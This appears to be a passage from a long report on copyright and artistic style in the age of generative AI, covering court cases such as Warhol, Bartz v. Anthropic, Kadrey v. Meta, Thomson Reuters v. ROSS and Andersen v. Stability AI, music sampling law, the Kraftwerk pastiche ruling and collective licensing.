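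The Supreme Court ruled 7-2 for Goldsmith. It considered only the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use, and only the 2016 license. The photograph and the silkscreen shared a purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and a new style or meaning was not enough to outweigh that. The ruling protects Goldsmith's photograph and gives Warhol's foundation no claim against people who imitate Warhol. For generative models, it matters most when a user uploads someone else's photograph and asks for it in another artist's style, because the new style does not by itself excuse copying the photograph.

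### Benjamin Sobel's challenge

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel thinks the usual rule is too simple. He argues in his article *Elements of Style* that "some of what we call style is copyrightable some of the time", in a passage the U.S. Copyright Office quotes. He adds that in some contexts courts regularly protect interests that emerge across several works.

The first half of his argument fits Steinberg's case well. What people call a style includes choices about composition, line and lettering, and a particular combination of them can be expression. Fictional characters illustrate the second half. No single drawing defines Garfield, yet the copyright owner can object to a picture of him in a pose nobody has drawn before. If copyright can cover a character developed over many comic strips, it isn't obvious why it could never cover a style developed over many paintings.

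Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, gave the strongest reply in comments to the Office. She wrote that a style identifiable only by looking at several works together is "far too abstract to merit copyright protection", and she doubted that even the stylistic features of a single work could qualify. The comparison with characters also has a weakness. Courts protect a character only if its traits are distinct enough to make it recognizable wherever it appears. A judge can list such traits for Garfield, but a list of the traits of Rutkowski's style would also describe the work of many other fantasy painters.

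Measurements of style support Samuelson here. Frochte found that some artists' works were typically closer to another artist's works than to one another. If a court gave each of these artists a right over a style, it would often have to decide which of two artists owned the same style. Sobel seems right that calling something a style should not end the analysis of a particular picture, but Samuelson also seems right that this does not give an artist rights over a whole manner of working.

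### Two statements from the Copyright Office

The U.S. Copyright Office has made two statements about style that seem at first to conflict. Part 1 of its report on copyright and AI was mainly about digital replicas, which are realistic synthetic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. The Office recommended a federal law against unauthorized replicas but advised Congress that the law should not cover artistic style.

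The Office did so despite taking the artists' complaints seriously. Commenters argued that human imitators had always needed time and skill, while a model could supply imitations almost without limit. One reported that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation. The Office thought that artists should have remedies for this kind of harm, and that other laws might already provide some. For example, the Lanham Act, the federal trademark and unfair competition law, forbids sellers from passing off their goods as someone else's. The Federal Trade Commission had commented that imitating a writer's style might be an unfair practice if it deceived consumers or exploited the writer's reputation. The Office said it might reconsider if these protections proved inadequate.

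The second statement came in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, which deals with training. The Office wrote that stylistic imitation "may impact the creator's market" even when an output is not substantially similar to any particular work. It cited the Writers Guild of America, which had complained that screenwriters would have to compete with scripts from models trained on their work.

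The two statements are about different questions. Part 1 is about whether an artist should have a right to stop imitations of her style, while Part 3 is about whether a developer that has already copied her works for training has a good defense. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, so the artist in the second case doesn't need a right over her style, only ownership of the works the developer copied. The imitations are then evidence of the harm that the copying did.

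A trespass case works similarly. A shopkeeper has no right to be free of competition, but if a rival breaks in and copies her customer list, a court can count the sales she lost as a result. A loss can therefore matter in a lawsuit even when the plaintiff had no general right to be protected from it. The comparison is imperfect because fair use may excuse copying, while burglary has no equivalent defense.

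Part 3 has less authority than a court ruling, and its standing within the government is uncertain. The Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress the day before the report's release and reportedly fired the head of the Copyright Office the day after, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre Publication Version of Third Report* (2025) noted that the Office had not yet issued a final version and that it was unclear how far the report would become policy.

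### How market dilution works

Market dilution is the theory that a large volume of AI output can harm the market for the works used in training, even if none of the output infringes. The argument has five steps.

1. A developer copies whole works to train a model, and so needs either a license or a defense such as fair use.
2. The model can then produce works of the same kind very quickly and cheaply.
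3. These compete with the originals. Each human author sells less or gets a smaller share of royalties, and audiences have more trouble finding the author's work.
4. The fourth fair use factor is the effect of the use on the market for the copied work. The Office reads "effect" broadly enough to include this loss.
5. A court weighs the loss with the other factors. If it is large enough, the defense fails and the developer is liable for the copying it did in training.

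The U.S. Copyright Office says, for example, that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels reach the market, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model learned from. Courts also ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so it is not enough for a developer to answer that its own model produces only a small share of the AI-generated works.

The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Meta had argued that the fourth factor covers substitutes for a particular work, not competition from other works of the same type. Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to authors' work, couldn't think of any fair use case that had taken such a broad approach. Another company warned that the theory could effectively ban the technology. *US Copyright issues pre publication version of 3rd report on AI training* (2025), a post on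 the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, called the theory new and untested. But the Office also thought that training a general model on large and diverse data would often be transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose, which favors fair use.

A footnote in the same report may reveal a more serious problem, because the Office accepts there that the harm must be to an interest that copyright protects. In the Google Books case, which concerned a searchable database of scanned books, the appeals court acknowledged that some people might not buy a book once a short excerpt had given them the fact they needed. The court did not count those lost sales, because copyright does not protect facts. It does not protect style either, so a developer can argue that sales lost to lawful imitations should not count.

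The best answer is probably that the two losses have different causes. Readers could have learned the fact in Google's excerpt from anyone, whereas an image model uses the artist's protected pictures to produce work that competes with hers. How much style matters in training cases may depend on whether judges accept this distinction.

Another difficulty is that almost any single work makes little difference to a large model. Meta has argued in court that no individual text materially contributes to its model's performance. If a developer had left one romance novelist's books out of its training data, the flood of AI romances would presumably have been just as large. She would still have a claim over the copying of her books, but it would be hard to blame the flood on that copying.

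Imitations of a named artist fit the theory better in this respect. Experiments by Verma and colleagues suggest that a model needs many pictures by an artist before it can imitate her well, so her own works matter to the result. The link is clearer with fine-tuning, since Ogbogu Kalu's model drew like Hollie Mengert only because he trained it on 32 of her illustrations. Part 1 had already noted that training on an artist's own works to imitate her style may sometimes support an infringement claim. But the claim belongs to whoever owns the copyright, so Disney might be able to sue over some of those pictures when Mengert could not.

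### Two judges, two days apart

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models. Both found the training itself to be fair use, but they disagreed sharply about market dilution.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models for training on their books. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative and compared the models to people who read in order to learn to write. When the authors objected that the models' output would compete with their books, Alsup answered that they could equally complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which would also produce competing works. In his view, copyright law promotes original work and does not shield authors from competition.

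Alsup's ruling did not cover infringing outputs, because the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. He also observed that the models had not reproduced any one author's identifiable expressive style for the public, and he left open whether copyright protects such a style. He refused to excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle those claims.

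Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Chhabria thought Alsup's comparison was poor, because a teacher does not create a product that lets one person generate countless competing books with little effort. He thought dilution would often be the strongest argument against fair use and would defeat the defense in many cases.

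Meta still won, because the authors had hardly argued dilution and offered no meaningful evidence of it. They had argued instead that Llama could repeat their text, but tests had not drawn more than 50 words from any of their books. They had also claimed the loss of fees for training licenses. Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, since authors would lose those fees only if the law already entitled them to charge. Alsup had also refused to count lost licensing fees. Chhabria's ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and he stressed that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

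Chhabria also thought that dilution would affect some authors more than others. He suggested that people who want a book by a famous writer will probably still buy it, while a flood of AI-generated novels could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. That makes sense if the competing books are generic, but it may underrate the risk to famous writers from a model that imitates what readers want from them. The fine-tuned models that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested beat skilled human imitators of celebrated novelists. However, readers never had to choose between an imitation and the novelist's own next book, which is the comparison Chhabria had in mind.

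An artist who wanted to use his theory today would have better evidence than the plaintiffs in Kadrey had, because studies of stock images and Japanese illustration have measured losses after AI-generated images entered a market. She would still have to connect those losses to the copying of her own works, which none of the studies does.

### The ROSS ruling and its limits

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first American appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use. It sided with the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. ROSS Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built an AI search tool for lawyers. It trained the tool partly on material derived from headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by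 editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The court held that this was not fair use.

ROSS had first argued that the headnotes were too close to the court opinions they summarized to qualify for copyright. The argument involved merger, a doctrine under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The court rejected the argument. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that the court found enough creativity in the editors' choices of which issue to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase the point. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong.

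The court then turned to fair use. ROSS's users saw passages from public court opinions and never the headnotes, but the judges treated training as an intermediate step toward a commercial product that did much the same job as Westlaw. They called the use "minimally transformative at best". Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and finds that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor".

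Developers of image and music models can point out that ROSS's tool retrieved existing text and generated nothing new. It also had one narrow purpose, while a general image generator makes logos, holiday cards and diagrams as well as fantasy paintings. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expected others to test its reasoning soon in cases that are. The ruling also does not bind courts in California, where artists are suing the image companies.

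Rights holders give the *Thomson Reuters* ruling more weight. Madigan (2026) makes their case in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The part of the reasoning most likely to carry over to generative models is that a developer cannot rely only on the fact that its users never see the training material. That could matter a good deal for a model fine-tuned on one illustrator's work and sold to her usual clients, since it would compete with her about as directly as ROSS did with Westlaw. It would matter less for a general model whose users only occasionally include her name in a prompt.

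The lower court had also accepted a kind of harm that both California judges rejected. Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes its conclusion that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools. If other courts agree, artists could show harm without proving that they lost sales to an imitation. As of November 5, 2026, American courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

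### What artists' names have done in *Andersen v. Stability AI*

The class action that three artists brought in January 2023 deals most directly with artists' names in prompts. Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz and Kelly McKernan, later joined by Greg Rutkowski, are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and the AI company Runway. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their first complaint in October 2023. One weakness was that the artists had conceded that an output was unlikely to closely match any particular training image.

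In August 2024 he let the main copyright claims in a revised complaint go ahead. The artists now argued that the model contains their works in compressed form, so distributing it amounts to distributing copies. They cited research in which models reproduced some training images, and a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. They also showed what Midjourney produced when they entered their names. If typing "Rutkowski" produces pictures that look like Rutkowski's, that supports the claim that the developer used his works, but it does not establish that the pictures infringe or that the model stores any particular painting.

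Names also mattered because Midjourney's chief executive had promoted a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles the generator could supposedly produce, and some of the plaintiffs were on it. Orrick allowed a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, because customers might have thought the artists had approved the product. He also allowed a claim based on trade dress, the distinctive look that tells buyers who made a product. Because these claims concern how Midjourney promoted its service, they would be much harder to bring against a company that didn't mention particular artists and let users type whatever names they liked.

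Orrick has decided only that the artists may try to prove these claims. He has not decided whether any of them is true, nor has he ruled on fair use. The next major hearing is set for September 2027, so a ruling on how the law treats prompts that name an artist is probably not coming soon.

### Lawful pictures, disputed training

On appeal, the startup ROSS asked whether fair use covered training data for a tool that "produced only non-infringing outputs", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. The answer for ROSS was no. If courts extend that answer to generative models, a user could request a castle in Rutkowski's style and lawfully publish a picture that copies none of his paintings, while the developer could owe damages for training the model.

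Conversely, a developer that licensed every picture in its training data could still infringe if its model reproduced a painting and the license did not allow that. Judges therefore have to examine the training and the output separately.

Refusing prompts that name an artist doesn't undo the copying a developer has already done to train its model, but it may still help in court. The U.S. Copyright Office lists instructions against imitating living artists among the safeguards developers use to prevent infringing outputs. It says that where such safeguards work, the third fair use factor, the amount taken, should weigh less heavily against the developer. So a company may have a legal reason to refuse a request even when the resulting picture would have been legal.

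## How were the disputes over music sampling settled?

Sampling means putting a piece of an existing recording into a new one. In the 1980s, affordable digital samplers let hip-hop producers loop a drum beat or a burst of horns from an old record under new vocals. Some producers layered a dozen or more samples in one song, and at first few asked permission. Then the owners of the old recordings began to sue. Their lawsuits led to a working system of licenses, though American courts still disagree about very small samples, and a German case over two seconds of rhythm has been running since 1999.

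### One song, two copyrights

Most recorded songs have two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody, harmony and words) and usually belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the recording, which is one particular performance of it, and usually belongs to a record label. In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), a case about Madonna's song "Vogue", the Ninth Circuit explained how judges distinguish the two. For the composition, they compare the written notes and ignore how the musicians played them. For the recording, they look at whatever is distinctive about the performance.

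A sample copies both a recording and the composition being played, so the producer needs permission from the label and the publisher, and a deal with one does not bind the other. The British band the Verve used an orchestral recording of the Rolling Stones' "The Last Time" in "Bitter Sweet Symphony" (1997). The band had a license for the recording but no secure deal for the composition, and it had to give up all of the new song's publishing income. Mick Jagger and Keith Richards returned their share in 2019.

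### The American cases

The first major ruling on sampling came after the rapper Biz Markie released "Alone Again" in 1991. The song looped the piano opening of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". Markie's side had asked for permission but released the song without getting it. Judge Kevin Duffy opened his opinion in *Grand Upright v. Warner* with "Thou shalt not steal", barred further sales and referred the matter to federal prosecutors, who brought no charges. He did not consider fair use or whether the sample was too small to matter. Cronin, in *410 F. 3d 792 (6th Cir. 2005)*, a comment on a later case, calls the opinion "dreadful". The ruling still led record companies to insist on permission before release.

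*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) was more favorable to borrowers. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked to license a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and released it anyway when the publisher refused. An appeals court presumed that the parody was unfair because it was commercial, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that presumption. It reasoned that a parody has to borrow enough for listeners to recognize its target, and that the group had taken the famous opening riff and first line but then added its own mocking words. The Court also said that copyright protects a publisher from a song that replaces the original in the market, but not from one that hurts sales by making people think less of the original. The case went back to the lower courts, and the parties settled.

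*Campbell* helps ordinary sampling less than its fame suggests, because the dispute was only about the composition, not the sound recording. The Court also said that borrowers have a weaker claim to fair use if they aren't commenting on the original and just want to get attention or save effort. Producers who sample a drum beat because they like it are rarely commenting on the drummer, and most people who type Greg Rutkowski's name into a prompt aren't commenting on his paintings.

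The next two cases each involved only one of a song's two copyrights. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), the Beastie Boys had sampled six seconds of a piece by the jazz flutist James Newton. They had licensed the recording from his label, but not the composition. The sample consisted of three notes, C, D-flat and C, sung over a C on the flute, and it appeared in their song more than forty times. Newton lost under the de minimis rule, which says that copying does not infringe if it is so trivial that an average audience would not recognize it. The court thought that listeners would not recognize Newton's work as a composer in so few notes. The sample's value lay mostly in how he played them, and the license from his label already covered his performance.

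*Bridgeport v. Dimension Films* (2005) was a dispute over a sampled recording. The rap group N.W.A had taken two seconds of a guitar solo from a song by George Clinton and Funkadelic, lowered the pitch and looped it to last seven seconds, according to Quimbee's *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. Dimension Films*. A film company then used N.W.A's song in a soundtrack. The law firm Proskauer (2004) told its clients that an existing license blocked the claim over the composition, so only the claim over the recording went ahead. The case was one of 476 that a judge had split from a single complaint against nearly 800 defendants.

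The trial judge thought the sample was too small to matter. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reversed him and announced a rule, "Get a license or do not sample." It reasoned that people sample a sound either to save money or to improve the new record, so even a tiny sample takes something of value.

Eleven years later the Ninth Circuit refused to follow that rule in the Madonna case. The label VMG Salsoul alleged that the producer Shep Pettibone had sampled a 0.23-second burst of horns from "Love Break", a record he had made in the early 1980s. If he did, he also raised its pitch, shortened it, added effects and surrounded it with other instruments. The label's own expert first concluded that Pettibone had sampled two different horn parts, then decided there was only one after hearing the separate tracks. The court observed that an average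 audience was unlikely to do better than a trained musician listening for the sample. It ruled for Madonna and Pettibone without deciding whether Pettibone had sampled the record.

### Imitation without copying

Both appeals courts were interpreting section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, which matters even more for style than for sampling. Under this section, the owner of a recording has no claim against a new recording that consists entirely of independently recorded sounds, even if those sounds imitate the original. An imitation made this way is called a soundalike. The House of Representatives report on the bill states, "Mere imitation of a recorded performance would not constitute a copyright infringement". This applies even if the imitator tries to match the original exactly.

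The Sixth Circuit had relied heavily on the word "entirely". It reasoned that if owners have no rights over recordings made entirely of new sounds, they must have rights over any recording that includes even a moment of the old ones. The Ninth Circuit called this a logical fallacy and gave an example. Grass is wet if it has rained, but it isn't necessarily dry if it hasn't, because someone may have watered the lawn. The court added that people can also cut a piece out of a photograph, and courts still apply the de minimis rule to photographs.

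The Ninth Circuit seems to have the better argument, but the Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement as of 2026, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*. A label that sells a record nationwide has good reason to follow the stricter rule.

Section 114(b) also gave producers a way around the labels. They could hire musicians to replay a part, and then they needed permission only for the composition. Dr. Dre did this for much of *The Chronic* (1992). The usual American position is roughly this:

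| What the producer does | Permission for the composition? | Permission for the recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Samples a recognizable passage | Yes | Yes |
| Replays the passage with new musicians | Yes | No |
| Samples a fragment too small to recognize | No | Depends on the court |
| Records new music in the same style | No | No |

The last row is the closest equivalent to a name prompt. Congress considered imitation and chose not to restrict it, though imitating a singer's voice in an advertisement can break other laws. Suno relied on section 114(b) in 2024 when it answered a lawsuit from the major record labels. The section may well protect songs that contain no sampled sound, but it does not excuse copying recordings to train the model, which was the labels' main complaint.

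### What clearing a sample involves

The industry calls getting these permissions "clearance". The producer, or a specialist working for the producer's label, finds out who owns the recording and the composition, sends them the new track and asks for a price. A composition with four writers may have four publishers, and all of them have to agree.

The label that owns the recording usually wants an advance and a royalty on each copy sold, or a flat fee. The publisher usually wants an advance and a share of the new composition, often between 15% and 50%, which makes the sampled songwriter a co-writer. The price rises with the length and prominence of the sample and the fame of its source. Some owners also demand that no other owner get better terms, so one expensive sample can raise the price of the others.

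Any owner can also refuse to license a sample. American law provides a compulsory license for cover versions at a set price, but has no equivalent for samples. In 2004 the producer Danger Mouse combined Jay-Z's vocals with music from the Beatles' *White Album*. EMI, which controlled the Beatles' recordings, demanded that he stop distributing the result, and it never had an ordinary commercial release.

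The timing of a request is also a problem. A producer who asks early has no finished track to play for the owner, but one who asks late has already spent money on the track and may have a release date, so the owner can charge more.

### The price of a collage

These costs are manageable for a song with one sample, but they add up quickly on an album made of hundreds of fragments. Suppose an album has 12 songs with 8 samples each, and labels ask for 10 cents per sample for each copy. The 96 samples cost $9.60 per copy in recording royalties alone, about the price of a downloaded album in 2010. Publishers also want shares of the new composition, and if the publishers of eight sampled songs each ask for 25%, their shares total 200%.

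In *Creative License* (2011), communications scholar Kembrew McLeod and law professor Peter DiCola did this kind of calculation for two real albums. They interviewed musicians, lawyers and clearance specialists to learn what samples typically cost. They then sorted each album's samples by how heavily the new song used them and how famous the source was, priced each one, and compared the total with what the album would earn.

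At those prices, Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990) would lose roughly $5 on every copy sold, and the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) would lose nearly $8. Most of the loss would come from royalties on each copy, so selling more copies would increase it. The Beastie Boys had cleared many of their samples at the time, when prices were much lower.

The estimate assumes that every owner would charge the going rate. In principle, the owners would all earn more by charging less, since an album that nobody can afford to release pays them nothing. But each owner would rather the others gave the discount, and a producer has no practical way to bargain with a hundred of them together. The estimate also leaves out refusals, which could stop the album no matter how much the producer offered.

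Producers adapted, and some kinds of music became rare. Chuck D of Public Enemy has said that it became easier to sample one groove than to make a collage from many pieces. Some producers turned to live musicians or hid their samples better. Taste and technology were changing too, so licensing costs can't explain everything about how hip-hop developed in the 1990s. Still, charging for each source encouraged producers to take more from fewer artists.

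### Did being sampled hurt the original?

The best-known attempt to measure how sampling affects sales of the original songs used an album by Gregg Gillis, who performs as Girl Talk. In November 2010 he released *All Day* free online, with more than 350 unlicensed samples. In *Fair Use, Girl Talk, and Digital Sampling* (2015), the legal scholar Michael Schuster compared sales of the sampled songs in the year before the release and the year after, and reported that they sold better afterward. The result was significant at the 92.5% level, a little short of the 95% that researchers usually require.

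Other events can also change a song's sales from year to year. Gillis mostly used familiar hits and left them easy to recognize, whereas an obscure funk drummer whose beat is used in someone else's song might gain nothing. Schuster, David Mitchell and Kenneth Brown later reported another positive effect in *Sampling Increases Music Sales* (2019). This limited evidence weighs against the fear that sampling takes buyers from the original.

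It would be a mistake to apply that finding to AI imitations. A listener who enjoys two seconds of an old song inside a new one has a reason to look for the old song. But someone who needs a fantasy painting for a book cover and can generate one in Rutkowski's style may have no reason to hire him.

### Kraftwerk's two seconds

The main European case involved the German electronic band Kraftwerk. In 1997 the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas took about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977) and looped it through "Nur mir", a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk's founders sued in 1999. According to Klassen-Rock (2026), the *Metall auf Metall* case went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice five times, its Constitutional Court once and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) twice.

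Kraftwerk argued, among other things, that the producers could have recorded the sequence themselves, as IPPT's *CJEU* (2026) recounts. German judges at first accepted that this made the sampling unlawful. The Constitutional Court overturned their rulings in 2016 because they had given too little weight to artistic freedom. The court thought replaying a part was no real substitute for sampling, since using the original sound is part of what defines hip-hop.

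In its first ruling, in 2019, the CJEU held that a label can prevent the use of even a very short sample, unless the producer has made it unrecognizable to the ear. This falls between the two American rules. A disguised fragment can be used without a license, as in the Madonna case, but a recognizable one generally needs a license, however short.

On June 7, 2021, Germany adopted an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, which EU law had long allowed. A pastiche is a work that openly imitates others. A Hamburg court decided that "Nur mir" had been lawful as a pastiche since that date, and the Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU what "pastiche" meant.

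The CJEU ruled on the pastiche exception on April 14, 2026, in case C-590/23. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche must call an existing work to mind while being noticeably different from it. It must also use characteristic elements of that work that copyright protects, and use them for an artistic or creative dialogue with the work that people can recognize as such. That dialogue can be an "overt stylistic imitation", a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Concealed imitation and plagiarism do not qualify.

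Nobody has to prove what the artist intended. It is enough that someone who knows the earlier work could recognize the pastiche. The judges were trying to balance owners' property rights against freedom of the arts. *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), reproduces a paragraph in which the judges describe sampling as a form of artistic expression.

On September 3, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice applied this test and ruled for Pelham. The Hamburg court had found that "Nur mir" was neither funny nor an imitation of Kraftwerk's style. But the song moved the rhythm into a different genre at a slower tempo, and people who knew the original could still recognize it. The court's summary, reproduced in *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (Beckmann, 2026), adds that owners usually can't use unfair competition law to stop copying that copyright law allows.

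The dispute is not quite over. Preiss (2026) reported that Kraftwerk may receive damages for nearly 20 years of the sample's use before the 2021 reform, with a decision expected by the end of the year. Germany's music industry association also thinks the ruling leaves too much open. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk* that the association asked which commercial samples will still need a license if moving one into another genre counts as a dialogue.

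That worry is reasonable, but the practical change may be small. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* points out that distributors usually require musicians to confirm that they have all the necessary rights. A musician with a good pastiche argument may pay the owner less, but will often still need the license to distribute the song.

### Could an AI imitation be a pastiche?

This exception excuses the use of protected elements, so most pictures that merely share an artist's style don't need it. IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) notes that the CJEU said nothing specific about imitating style. However, the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had warned that style is not always free to imitate. Someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may copy a combination of features original enough for copyright to protect. Saul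 Steinberg won his case over the *Moscow on the Hudson* poster on similar grounds.

TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche* argues that the exception could cover many AI outputs that borrow protected elements, such as a picture of Superman in the style of the painter Caspar David Friedrich. Under the new test, intention doesn't matter as long as people who know the sources can recognize the reference, which answers the old objection that a model cannot intend a tribute.

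The same article sets out limits. A model that reproduces a training image copies it without any dialogue, and a generic fantasy landscape refers to no particular work. EU law also requires that exceptions not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. The CJEU did not discuss this requirement, but according to TechnoLlama, large-scale commercial imitation that replaces the original in its market could fail it.

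That last limit is probably the most important for a living artist. A fan's picture that openly combines Rutkowski's best-known dragon with a Tokyo subway station has a fair chance of qualifying as a pastiche. If a company sells thousands of close variations on the same dragon to his usual clients, those pictures are much less likely to qualify. The exception, as the CJEU described it, concerns the finished work, so it gives a developer no obvious defense for having trained on his pictures.

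### How far the comparison with AI goes

Licensing served the owners of large catalogs best. They received advances, royalties and shares of new songs, which only sometimes reached the musicians on the old records. Successful artists who could afford a famous sample also did well. Licensing mostly hurt producers who worked with many small fragments, and listeners who would have liked to hear the results. George Clinton did not own the composition of his own song in the Bridgeport case, just as Hollie Mengert did not own some of the illustrations that Ogbogu Kalu used to imitate her.

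AI training has the same problem of many small contributions, but on a much larger scale. If contacting the owner of each of CLIP's 400 million training images took five minutes, the requests alone would take about 33 million hours, or more than 16,000 years of full-time work. A rule like the one in *Bridgeport* would therefore favor developers that can buy whole catalogs from a few large companies, and those companies would get most of the money.

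The comparison with sampling is weaker for the finished work. VMG Salsoul's experts could name the exact moment in "Love Break" that they thought Pettibone had taken. A picture in Rutkowski's style may contain no part of any of his paintings, so there may be nothing to clear. Sampling law never gave musicians control over their style, and section 114(b) expressly denied it to the owners of recordings. Congress made that choice long before generative models existed and might choose differently now.

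High clearance costs are also a poor excuse for ignoring the wishes of one named artist. A developer that trains on hundreds of millions of pictures can fairly say it could not ask everyone, but Kalu imitated only Mengert and could have asked with a single email.

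## How does collective licensing pay many creators at once?

Ogbogu Kalu needed permission from one illustrator and a few of her clients. But a bar that plays recorded music for ten hours needs permission for about 150 songs, many with several writers and publishers. If it took ten minutes to agree on a price for each song, the bar would spend 25 hours negotiating for one day's music, and most of the fees would be worth less than the time. Songwriters, for their part, can't check what thousands of bars, shops and radio stations are playing.

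In music, collective management organizations license many creators' works together and distribute the fees to them. American composers and publishers founded one, ASCAP, in 1914. They usually sell a blanket license, which covers their whole repertoire for one fee. Some now offer licenses to AI companies, but few companies have bought one.

### From the bar to the songwriter

Songwriters and publishers authorize a collecting society to license their works, and the society makes agreements with societies abroad, so a bar in Munich can play Swedish songs under a German license. The German music society GEMA represents more than 100,000 members and over two million rights owners worldwide, according to its *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

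The society then sets a tariff, or standard price. A radio station typically pays a percentage of its revenue, and a bar may pay according to its size. Neither pays more for playing another song, whereas a producer who clears samples pays for each one.

Since the fee doesn't depend on which songs are played, the society needs separate data to decide who gets the money. Streaming services record every play, but most bars don't, so societies take samples or assume that bars play roughly what the radio plays.

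Next the society deducts its costs. DACS and PICSEL, two British societies for visual artists, together collect about £26 million and keep around 15%, according to the photographers' group EPUK. That leaves about £22 million for the artists. A music society divides the money left after costs among the songs in its data, then splits each song's share between its writers and publishers.

Sampling can miss creators whose work gets few plays. Suppose a society collects $1 million from bars and deducts 15%, leaving $850,000. The bars play songs a million times in a year, so each play should earn 85 cents. Logging every play would cost too much, so the society logs a random 1% of them, or 10,000 plays, and pays $85 for each one logged.

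| | Famous songwriter | Little-known songwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual plays | 50,000 | 50 |
| Fair share | $42,500 | $42.50 |
| Average number of plays logged | 500 | 0.5 |
| Likely payment | Between about $38,800 and $46,200 | Nothing (60% chance), $85 (31%), $170 or more (9%) |

This method is fair on average. If 100 songwriters had 50 plays each, their combined payment would be about right, but roughly 60 of them would get nothing. A bigger sample would help, but its cost would come out of the same pool. Sampling only large radio stations would be worse. A songwriter whose music mostly plays in small clubs would then be underpaid every year, because the errors would not average out over time.

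Creators can go unpaid even when the data on use are complete. In 2021, streaming services paid about $424 million in past royalties to the Mechanical Licensing Collective, an American body that licenses songs for streaming. The services knew how often people had played the songs but had not matched the songs to their owners.

### What keeps a society from overcharging

A society that controls most popular music has a lot of power over its customers. In 1940 ASCAP asked American broadcasters for much higher fees. The broadcasters had already set up a rival society, BMI, and they kept ASCAP's songs off the air for about ten months of 1941. That year the Justice Department brought antitrust cases against both societies, and both accepted consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements.

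The decrees, as later amended, require ASCAP and BMI to license anyone who asks and to treat similar customers alike. Songwriters can still sell licenses directly. If a society and a customer can't agree on a price, a federal judge in New York can set a reasonable one, and the customer can keep playing the music in the meantime. ASCAP's decree added this procedure, which lawyers call the rate court, in 1950, but BMI's did not until 1994.

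The television network CBS argued that the blanket license was price fixing because thousands of competing songwriters were selling through one seller. Courts normally condemn price fixing without looking at its effects. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court refused to do so for the blanket license, reasoning that it is to some extent a different product from many individual licenses because it gives immediate access to an enormous catalog that no songwriter could offer alone. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at the license's effect on competition, and an appeals court upheld the license in 1980 because CBS could realistically have bought rights directly from the owners.

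Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, pointed out a drawback for lesser-known creators. A network with a blanket license pays the same whether it uses a current hit or an unknown song, so a new songwriter can't win work by charging less.

The U.S. Copyright Office concludes from these cases that collective licensing for AI training can be lawful if developers can still license directly from individual owners. Writers and illustrators are less sure. The Authors Guild told the Office that antitrust law makes it risky for them to form societies that set prices, and the Office encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance. ASCAP faces a different obstacle because its decree restricts it to public performance rights. The decree would probably have to change before ASCAP could license the copying of songs for training.

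### Licensing people who never joined

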